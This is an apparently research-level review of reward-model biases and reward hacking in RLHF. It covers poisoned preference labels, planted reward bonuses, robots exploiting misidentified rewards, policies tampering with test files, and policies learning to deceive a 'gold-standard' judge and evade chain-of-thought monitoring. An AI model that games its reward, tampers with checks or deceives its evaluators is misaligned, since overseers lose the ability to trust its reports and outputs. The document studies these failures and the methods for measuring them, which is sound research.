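*RLHFPoison* (Jiongxiao Wang et al., 2023) relabelled 5% of the pairs in a dataset of safety preferences. A policy trained on the resulting reward model gave longer answers than a policy from the clean data on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 68.9%, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the change.

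The poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher in 50% of test pairs, up from 42% with clean labels. By that measure, the relabelling removed a bias towards short answers rather than creating a strong one towards long answers. It's also unclear whether the reward model learned to reward length itself. Longer answers also differ from shorter ones in content, detail and tone, and relabelling rewards those differences too. Inserting a phrase or stripping a list isolates the planted feature much better.

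Researchers can plant a bias using only correct labels and unedited text, by choosing which examples to keep. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues turned collections of reviews into preference pairs in which the preferred response names the review's true sentiment and the rejected response names the opposite. They then filtered the collections so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. A reward model trained on these pairs can do well by associating food with praise. Ng and colleagues similarly linked colour to positive shoe reviews and size to negative ones. When they varied these links at test time, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, well below chance, so it must have relied heavily on the concepts.

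In these review experiments, the misleading cue is in the prompt and affects which of two answers scores higher. The word "positive" scores higher or lower depending on what the review is about, so the cue's effect can't be a bonus b(x, y) added to a response's score for containing a feature.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses in which the safe one is always preferred, and inserts the same emoji into both, a different number of times in each. The safe response usually has more emojis in training and usually has fewer in the test. The paper uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, so the bias is in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities.

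The Bayes calculation also applies to such counts. Suppose the preferred response has one extra emoji three times as often as it has one fewer, and two extra nine times as often as two fewer. If placement depends only on the label, each extra emoji adds ln 3, or 1.10 points, to the reward.

Moya and colleagues also analyze policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, some relevant to quality and some spurious. They describe two ways such a policy can come to rely on a spurious feature. In the first, the feature is more common in winners on average, which is what inserting a phrase achieves. The phrase recipe doesn't use the second, which they call leakage, where differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in real quality, so the feature partly predicts the winner because quality does.

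Their second task relies on such a correlation. A model has to recommend one of two invented hotels, whose value depends on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term. Seven other fields, including the building's age, have no effect on the value but correlate with it in training. In the ideal Bradley-Terry case this would be harmless, because if a reward model estimated the true value of both hotels exactly, using the building's age would not improve its predictions. Leakage becomes a problem when the model estimates quality imperfectly, as is normal with text.

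### Earlier experiments with simulated robots

Researchers first studied nuisance features in preference learning outside language models, in simulated tasks where a program defines the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three such tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. The true reward determined the preference in each pair of recorded movements, and a reward model learned from up to 52,326 pairs.

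The reward models agreed with the preferences on 93 to 98% of new test pairs, but robots trained on them mostly failed:

| Task | Accuracy of the reward model | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so poor optimisation can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The true reward didn't depend on speed, apart from a penalty on the robot's actions, but fast movement and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data. A weak preference for speed made little difference on the recorded movements, but a large one once the robot reached speeds that the recordings didn't contain.

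Tien and colleagues then removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, a few at a time. Performance on the reaching task improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This is a limited kind of planting, because the researchers controlled which irrelevant inputs the reward model could see but not how strongly they correlated with the reward, which a placement rate would set.

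In the feeding task, almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, rather than a smaller absolute distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the signed distance is negative. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the reward should depend on the distance to the mouth.

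## Is the true reward really known by construction?

Researchers who add a bonus to a score know the gap between the proxy reward and the reference reward exactly, because they created it. It doesn't follow that they know the true reward. CHERRL's reference score comes from an ordinary judge, so it still contains noise ε and the judge's own biases, the term B in Xuekang Wang and colleagues' model:

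$$r_{\text{proxy}} - r_{\text{true}} = c\cdot b + B + \varepsilon$$

The training log records c·b for every response, but not B. The paper's notation labels the reference score "unbiased", which means only that nobody has added a bonus to it.

### Training without the planted bias

CHERRL includes two control runs, in which Qwen3-4B trained on the reference score alone:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on HealthBench | After training on VerInstruct |
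|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 42.8 | 47.4 | not reported |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.7 | not reported | 33.3 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult general requests) | 10.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Each policy improved at the kind of task it trained on and got worse at something else. The fall in the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1 could be due to noise, specialisation or a fault in the reference reward.

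Noise is hard to rule out, because Xuekang Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for these scores. All eight trained policies in their tables, with and without a planted bias, score below 4.5 on WritingBench, which suggests a real decline. But all eight comparisons use the same measurement of the untrained model, so if that score was high by chance, every policy would look worse by comparison.

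Specialisation means that a policy trained only on medical conversations loses some skill at other writing, which could happen even if the medical reward were perfect. The smaller fall after training on VerInstruct, a broader set of instructions, fits this explanation. The Arena-Hard score fits it less well, because it fell after training on VerInstruct but not after training on HealthBench.

Finally, the policy may have learned a habit that the judge or its rubric overrates, and carried it into its other writing. The gain on HealthBench doesn't count against this, because that benchmark uses the same kind of rubric as the training reward. The gain on IFBench is better evidence of real improvement, because a program can check that benchmark's constraints.

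Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a rubric can mislead training in this way even when no bias has been planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. In ratings made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

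One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. For HealthBench's rubrics, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. Another limitation is that the raters were models, but model judges more often err in favour of long answers, so bias is a less likely explanation for their verdict against these longer ones.

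This makes a fault in CHERRL's reference plausible, but it doesn't show what caused the fall in WritingBench scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the policy's answers got worse on the same kind of medical question it was trained on, which specialisation can't explain. The equivalent test for CHERRL would be to grade the control run's medical answers without the rubric.

Whatever its cause, the drop in writing score without a planted bias affects how to read the runs with one. In the HealthBench runs, the policies with a planted lexical or tone bias scored 4.0 on WritingBench, 0.5 points below the untrained model, but 0.4 points of that loss also appeared without a planted bias.

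The format experiments have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, trained without any bold examples, preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, which alone is weak evidence of a natural bias. But a policy they trained on this reward model's rankings used more bold text and more lists than before, even though the reward model had preferred lists in only 51% of pairs. Formatted responses may also have had better content, or the reward model may have favoured something that accompanies formatting. Either way, removing a feature from the data didn't produce a reference reward model that was neutral about that feature when used to train a policy.

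### How much is known about each kind of reference

Papers use "true reward" for very different things. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), one true reward is an exact match with the correct letter in a multiple-choice test, but some others include scores from GPT-5-mini or GPT-5. The table ranks common references from best to least understood.

| Reference reward | Example | What remains unknown |
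|---|---|---|
| A program that defines the task | A word limit | Whether the task covers what users want |
| A program that samples the task | Unit tests for code | How the code behaves on other inputs |
| A judge with a rubric | CHERRL's reference score | Whether the verdicts are right and the rubric complete |
| A learned reward model | The "gold" model of Gao and colleagues | Which features raise the score |

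In some studies, a program defines the task, as in Egashira and colleagues' sums of decimals and the number puzzle in *Countdown-Code* (2026). In the puzzle, the policy earns the proxy reward by passing a test file that it can tamper with, while a hidden check compares its answer with the original puzzle. Even simple checks can reject correct answers, though. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers were given the same set of correct answers, written in a different form, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

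**Programs that sample the task.** Unit tests check code on only a few inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that multiplying the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 80 lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

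A judge that scores with a rubric can misapply it, and the rubric can omit something important. Gupta and Joshi stress the difference because a better judge fixes only the misapplied criteria. In their medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that a weak judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint. The share that all three frontier models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the policy trained with the strong judge lost to the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

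A learned reward model's criteria are implicit in its weights, so a reader can't inspect them as they could a rubric. Gao and colleagues' gold model is a special case because it produced all the preference labels in their experiment, which makes it exactly the true reward of a simulated labeller. This doesn't establish how well that labeller represents people.

The ranking orders references by how well we understand them, and a better-understood reference isn't always a better measure of quality. For example, we understand a word limit perfectly, but we can learn almost nothing about how good a response is from whether it meets the limit.

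### Three tasks with programmed rewards

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it is hacking its reward. They paired a true reward with a misspecified one in each of three tasks so that a program could label hacking. They then trained one policy on each reward, using three base models and three random seeds.

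| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward | Hack rate, trained on true reward | Hack rate, trained on misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 1 for at most N words | 1 for more than N words | 0% | 100% |
| Judging two responses | Closeness to a 0.5/0.5 split | Closeness to 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Coding | 1 for passing all 10 tests | 1 for passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

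In the word-limit task, Yan and Hewitt set the limit N so that about 90% of the base model's ordinary responses would fit, which put N between 909 and 1,472, depending on the model. The true reward is known completely, but a one-word reply to any instruction gets the maximum reward. When they asked a language model to infer this reward from scored examples, it wrote in one description that a response scores well "regardless of its relevance, accuracy, or helpfulness".

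In the judging task, the policy receives one response from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, labelled by model family, and divides one point between them. Human raters had scored every pair as a tie, so a policy can earn the full true reward by always answering 0.5/0.5, without reading either response. The formula for the true reward is exact, but it depends on human votes, and a tied vote doesn't prove that two responses are equally good.

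The coding task's tests only sample a program's behaviour, and Yan and Hewitt acknowledge that passing all ten doesn't guarantee a correct solution. Their definition of hacking is also loose here, since it includes a program that passes only seven tests because of an accidental bug but excludes a deliberately broken program that fails all ten. Accidental bugs explain the 11 to 15% hack rate among policies trained on the true reward. Their main measure of monitoring corrects for these bugs by subtracting the control policy's hack rate.

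Another difference from a planted bonus is that the policy cannot maximise these misspecified rewards and the true reward together. In the word-limit task, the misspecified reward is one minus the true reward, so no response can do well on both. In the judging task, each 0.1 that the policy moves from an even split towards 0.9 for Gemini raises the misspecified reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. In the coding task, the two rewards can both be 0 but never both 1. CHERRL's bonus is added to the reference score, so the policy can in principle maximise both. A perfect response that also praises itself earns 1.0 + 0.5, the highest score available.

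A fall in the true reward therefore means different things in the two designs. When the rewards are opposites, any policy that learns the misspecified reward loses true reward by definition. With a bonus, the reference score need not fall, so a fall is evidence about how the policy learns. Egashira and colleagues' keyword checker is in between, because a response can be correct and contain the keyword, but once it contains the keyword, being correct earns nothing extra.

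Yan and Hewitt also ran the word-limit task without mentioning the limit in the prompt. The reward no longer contradicted the instructions but remained the opposite of the true reward. Two of the base models still exceeded the limit every time, and the third did so 66% of the time.

### What the gap leaves out

If the bonus c is 0.5 and the planted feature spreads from none of the responses to 40% of them, the average gap between proxy and reference reward rises from 0 to 0.20. Suppose the policy also learns to pad its answers with facts that satisfy the rubric, so that true quality falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while the judge's own bias adds 0.10 to the reference score. The proxy now overstates true quality by 0.30, but the gap includes only the 0.20 from the bonus. Because the reference score stays at 0.60, the planted bias appears to have done no harm to quality.

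In a control run, the gap is zero at every step, even if the policy exploits the judge. CHERRL's measure of hacking onset requires a gap, so it cannot detect hacking in these runs.

The reference judge may also score responses higher for having the planted feature. If it gives 0.1 points more to a response that praises itself, the policy trains on an effective bonus of 0.6, while the log records only the planted 0.5. Researchers could measure this difference before training by having the reference judge score pairs of responses that differ only in the planted feature.

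In the worst case, the policy fools the reference as thoroughly as it fools the proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the policies also earned very high scores from the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to deceive that judge, even though its prompt included a rule against such attempts. Comparing the proxy and reference scores alone would have suggested that training had worked very well.

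### Checks that help

A control run shows the effect of the reference reward alone, which makes it a better baseline than the untrained model. It needs repeating with several random seeds, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi note that several central results in this field, including those of CHERRL and Mahmoud and colleagues, come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

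Held-out benchmarks can expose faults in the reference if they measure quality differently. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with a weak judge. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, made every 20 steps, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts. The paper cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

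Benchmarks that rely on judges can fail too. One of Liu and colleagues' deceptive policies, trained from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes.

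Human ratings avoid mistakes that only models share, but what they test depends on the raters' instructions. CHERRL had two of its authors grade responses from 24 randomly chosen training steps, and their scores differed from the reference judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's error is in both the proxy and the reference, so it cancels out of the gap between them and doesn't undermine the measured onsets. But the two raters used the same rubric as the judge, so they tested whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, not whether the rubric measures quality. And because 0.095 is an average of absolute differences, it can't show whether the judge became more generous as training went on.

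A stronger test would have people grade early and late responses from both the control run and the biased run, without seeing the rubric or knowing which training step each response came from. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, a study needs about 400 responses from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 in quality.

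## What does a policy do when it is trained on a planted bias?

In every CHERRL run where hacking appeared, the policy ended up worse at its own task than a policy trained without the bonus for the planted feature. In theory, if the feature has nothing to do with quality and the policy optimises perfectly at a fixed KL penalty, its responses acquire the feature and stay as good as they would have been without the bonus, but real training doesn't meet these conditions.

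### The ideal case

The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}. When the proxy reward is a reference score q plus a bonus c·b, this factor splits into e^{q/β} for quality and e^{cb/β} for the feature. If the feature occurs independently of q in the starting policy's responses to a prompt, the two parts act separately, and

$$\frac{P^*(b=1)}{P^*(b=0)} = e^{c/\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(b=1)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(b=0)}$$

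With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds of the feature grow 148-fold. A feature that starts in 2% of responses ends up in 75% of them, one that starts in 0.1% ends up in 13%, and one that never occurs stays at zero. The bonus does not change the distribution of q, so if q is the true reward, the bias does not lower it.

This works because β penalises each unit of drift from the starting model but doesn't limit the total. Suppose that quality q is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises average quality by 0.40, which requires a KL divergence of 2.0 (in natural-log units). Raising the feature from 2% to 75% adds another 2.4. If developers instead cap the total KL divergence at 2.0, the policy that maximises the proxy uses about half of it on the feature, and average quality rises by only 0.29.

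Even at a fixed β, the bonus lowers quality if the feature makes responses worse. If the feature lowers q by 0.2, adding it still gains 0.3 points of proxy reward, so the share of responses with the feature rises from 2% to 29%. Without the bonus, the feature would have almost disappeared and the average reference score would have been about 0.06 higher. At β = 0.05, the difference is 0.18.

Best-of-two sampling is a simple example of limited optimisation. A model writes two responses and keeps the one with the higher proxy reward. Let quality follow a standard normal distribution, let a fair coin decide whether each response has the feature, and let c = 1. Choosing by quality alone gives an expected quality of 1/√π = 0.564. Half the time, both responses have the feature or neither does, and the bonus changes nothing. The other half of the time, the response with the feature wins unless it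 is worse by more than one point, and the expected quality of the winner is

$$\sqrt{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.439$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The average of the two cases is 0.502, a loss of 11%, although the feature and quality are independent. The feature's share rises from 50% to 63%. There is only one choice to make, and whenever the bonus decides it, quality doesn't.

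GRPO has a similar limit because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If the reference scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.15 and half the responses get an unrelated bonus of 0.5, the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.29. A given difference in quality then affects the advantages about half as much as it would without the bonus. It regains its full effect once every response has the feature that earns the bonus.

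### CHERRL's eight runs

In six of the eight runs by Xuekang Wang and colleagues, the proxy reward kept climbing while the reference score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, the scores stayed close together until training ended.

| Task set | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
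| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | | |
| HealthBench | Format | none | | |

(One table in the paper gives the lexical label to the HealthBench run with onset 460, but its other tables agree on the labels here.)

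Onset is the first step at which the reward gap and the feature's share of high-scoring responses both reach their thresholds. At c = 0.5, the gap thresholds correspond to 16, 20 or 24% of all responses earning the bonus, and the thresholds for the share are 15, 20, 25 and 30%. Xuekang Wang and colleagues average both measurements over five neighbouring steps, and skip the share at any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring responses. The table gives the most common onset across the twelve pairs of thresholds, taking the earlier step in a tie, and the range across all twelve. A narrow range means that the choice of thresholds makes little difference, but the range doesn't measure how much the onset would vary with the random seed.

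Hacking also lowered scores on the benchmark closest to each training task:

| Policy | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Tone | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three biased policies trained on VerInstruct ended up below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone policies kept a little of the improvement that training would otherwise have brought. Self-praise did the most damage on both task sets even though it appeared last, so a bias that appears late is not necessarily mild. Self-praise was also the feature that least often accompanied successful answers, which fits the ideal case, where a bias lowers quality when the feature conflicts with it. With one run per setting,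 this is only suggestive.

Results on general benchmarks were less consistent. The self-praise policy trained on HealthBench fell to 3.3 on WritingBench, compared with 4.1 for its control. But the one trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than its control's 8.5. Xuekang Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the policies' new habits happen to score well with Arena-Hard's judge.

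### Are features that go with success found sooner?

Xuekang Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of onsets to entanglement. They reason that a feature that often accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, while one that accompanies bad answers has to overcome a disadvantage. They measure entanglement with the odds ratio in the table above, which is the odds of the feature among successful responses (those with a reference score above 0.5) divided by its odds among the rest, over the first 60 steps. At a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, about 5.6% of successful ones would.

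Within each task set, biases with higher odds ratios always appeared earlier. Across all six runs the rank correlation is −0.83, and a random ordering would give a correlation at least this negative about 3% of the time. Much of this correlation comes from self-praise, which has the lowest odds ratio and the latest onset on both task sets. Among the other four runs the correlation is only −0.4, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was third to appear. Any other difference between self-praise and the other biases would explain the overall pattern about as well.

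The differences in entanglement also look too small to explain a sevenfold range of onsets. Suppose half of the responses without the feature succeed, with a success scoring 1 and a failure 0. An odds ratio of 0.53 then lowers the average reference score of responses with the feature by 0.15, and an odds ratio of 1.09 raises it by 0.02. The policy's total incentive to use the feature is the planted bonus plus this difference, so it ranges from 0.35 to 0.52. In the check on bonus size, raising c from 0.3 to 1.0, a larger change, at most halved the time to onset.

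That check is also the best available test of the entanglement explanation, because Xuekang Wang and colleagues measured the odds ratio again in each run:

| Bonus size (c) | Lexical on HealthBench: onset | Odds ratio, 60 steps (30 steps) | Format on VerInstruct: onset | Odds ratio, 60 steps (30 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 (0.77) | 316 | 0.88 (0.93) |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 (0.78) | 301 | 0.86 (1.01) |
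| 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 (0.81) | 262 | 0.95 (1.07) |

The data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that features with lower odds ratios take longer to find at every bonus size. The format feature always appeared much later, but it has the lower odds ratio only at c = 0.5. At c = 0.3 and c = 1.0 it has the higher one, and over the first 30 steps it has the higher one at all three sizes.

Within each setting, the 30-step odds ratio rises as the onset gets earlier. But all three runs of a setting start from the same policy, so their odds ratios should start out equal. Any later difference comes from chance or from training itself, and training can raise the odds ratio without any real entanglement. Suppose that 40% of responses succeed and 2% have the feature in steps 1 to 30, and that 60% succeed and 10% have it in steps 31 to 60. Even if success and the feature are unrelated at every step,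 pooling the 60 steps gives an odds ratio of 1.33, because both became more common. Early spread of a feature would therefore tend to raise its odds ratio, whereas the proposed explanation is that a higher odds ratio causes earlier spread.

### Does the starting frequency explain onset?

A simpler explanation is that a policy finds common features sooner because it samples them more often. Xuekang Wang and colleagues suggest this for the two runs without hacking, since polite closings are unusual in instruction following and rigid layouts are unusual in medical answers. Their tables don't give starting frequencies for the other six runs, and we can't infer them from the odds ratio, because an odds ratio of 1 is compatible with a feature appearing in 1% of responses or in half of them.

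*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the AI company Prime Intellect, varied the frequency directly. Researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word per run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
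| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but "Tuesday" still reached 47.7% by step 100. The exact shape of the relationship is uncertain because the three rarest words probably turned up only once, twice and three times in 640 stories (all the shares are multiples of 1 in 640). According to the post, the effect of frequency flattens out below 1%, but its figures suggest the opposite. Each doubling of the starting share saved about 15 steps between "ocean" and "midnight", and about 3 steps between "midnight" and "forgotten".

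Rewarding a rare feature can also change much else in what the policy writes. The policy that learned to include "Tuesday" started telling different stories, in which "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "river" 10 points. Learning to include "copper" caused almost no such changes, since a copper key fits easily into a forest story.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that frequency matters. It reverses CHERRL's design by leaving the flaws of existing judges unchanged and setting how often the policy initially produces responses that exploit them. The judges compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one, but some also accept empty responses such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3,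 1.2 or 4.0% of them with each of 14 such patterns. They then multiplied how often the policy produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it, and by the 256 responses in each training step, to get the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which they call exposure.

The policy learned to exploit a planted pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in 6 of these runs, and frequency alone in 2. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long to be exploited. Six further runs planted only two patterns each, chosen so that the judge accepted the more frequent one less often. Exposure again predicted which pattern the policy exploited first in all six. In four of them it was the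 more frequent pattern, which the policy produced 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other.

In CHERRL, the second judge is meant to accept the planted feature every time, so exposure depends only on how often the feature appears at the start of training. If the same rule held there, a feature that started in 0.3% of responses would take about seven times as long to reach onset as one that started in 2%. The observed onsets also span about a factor of seven. A polite closing line and a note of self-praise could plausibly differ that much in starting frequency, but nobody has measured this.

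A feature can be too rare for a policy to find in a run of ordinary length, although Prime Intellect concludes that no feature is too rare. Before fine-tuning, Lyu and colleagues' model produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and their three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. CHERRL's two runs without hacking are consistent with this, and might have shown hacking with more training.

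### What can six runs show?

The onset of hacking depends on more than how often a policy hacks at the start of training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes, using two sizes of Qwen3. They define onset as the first step at which half of a policy's responses are hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach this point. The learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts also changed the onset. They designed prompt orders to delay hacking and picked four with the help of a simulator. These four nearly doubled the time to onset compared with four ordinary orders.

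This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who kept most of these settings fixed and compared patterns. It does mean that comparisons within one of CHERRL's two task sets are more trustworthy than comparisons between them, where the prompts and rubrics also differ.

Repeated runs of the same recipe also differ. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and the rank correlation between their orderings of the recipes was only 0.67. A single run should be less reliable than a median of five. If CHERRL's runs vary as much, the order of its three earliest onsets (68, 91 and 116) could easily change in a repeat. The gap between these and the two self-praise runs is probably real, but we can't tell from six single runs whether self-praise was late because it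 was rare, because it went with worse answers, or for some other reason. Researchers could separate the first two explanations by using Lyu and colleagues' method to fine-tune the policy to produce every feature equally often, and then varying only the entanglement.

The difficulty of the task also affects how quickly a policy learns the bias. Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" on prompts with up to nine checkable constraints and varied only how the constraints counted toward the task score. When a response had to meet all nine to score anything, half the responses contained "silver" by step 38. Reaching that level took 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted, and 77 when the score was an average over seven constraints. In the first two cases, nearly all responses got the same task score, so the bonus for "silver" accounted for most of the difference in reward within each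 group. Forbidding the letter "v", which should have kept "silver" out, led to more hacking, apparently because it also made the task score harder to raise.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. On easy problems, most honest answers already earned the full reward, so the policy gained little by getting a fake answer accepted. A planted bonus is added on top of the score, so even a perfect answer can earn more by triggering it. It can therefore cause hacking on easy tasks where a judge that merely accepts bad answers would not.

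### Are harder features exploited more slowly?

CHERRL also found that, after onset, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the format bias. Xuekang Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the layout, since Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

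This explanation is plausible but rests on a single slow run. The other three biases are all near the top of the scale, so they can't show whether speed changes gradually with difficulty. A limit on ability should also matter most near 66%, the share the model managed on request, but the slow part came while the format's share of high-scoring responses was rising from 20% to 30%. Alternatively, VerInstruct's own constraints may often rule out a three-part layout, which would slow its spread however easily the model could write it.

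The layout's slow spread also affects its measured onset. By a smoothed count, the layout had reached 20% of high-scoring responses at step 171, 130 steps before the recorded onset. The lexical feature on HealthBench reached 20% at step 93, two steps after its recorded onset. For the format bias, much of the slow growth that is supposed to follow onset therefore happened before the recorded onset, so CHERRL's two findings are not fully independent.

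### Policies trained on format-biased reward models

The experiments above gave every response with the feature the same bonus. Zhang and colleagues instead trained policies on reward models that had learned a preference for bold text and lists from planted pairs, and found that these policies also amplified the bias. In best-of-n sampling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote n responses and a reward model with both biases picked one. As n grew, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

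They then compared three training methods, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, the starting model writes five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on these pairs. Online iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds, and the latest policy writes the responses for each round. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains on fresh responses throughout.

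| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Online iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Online methods amplified bold text far more than offline DPO did. For lists, PPO was only 2.1 points ahead of offline DPO, a gap that could be chance with 805 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy that keeps generating new responses keeps finding new ways to exploit the reward model. They note that one online round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training with all 60,000, so offline training wasn't limited by a lack of data.

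But the methods also differed in how far the policy could drift. Online DPO updated its reference model after every round, so the KL penalty applied to each round separately. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12. Three rounds with the same effect would multiply them by about 1,600, far more than the factor of about 99 for online DPO, so the moving reference model alone could account for the difference. PPO began with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. An experiment that gave every method the same total KL divergence from the starting model would show whether fresh responses matter in themselves.

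The win rates in the table rose together with the formatting, so the online policies probably improved in other ways too. The size of that improvement is hard to know because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4, is itself strongly biased toward bold text. We also cannot attribute all of the extra formatting to the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested a published policy that other researchers had trained with online DPO from the same starting model, using a reward model with no planted bias. It used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than any policy in the table.

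## What do naturally acquired reward model biases look like?

Nobody planted a bias in the reward model behind that last policy, so there is no record of which features it overrates, by how much, or on which prompts. Researchers must infer these from its scores, and their answers depend on the model, the prompts and the measurement method.

### Counterfactual pairs

Simply comparing the average scores of responses with and without a feature can be a misleading way to measure how much a reward model favors that feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RATE*. If the negative responses in a test set also contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize negativity.

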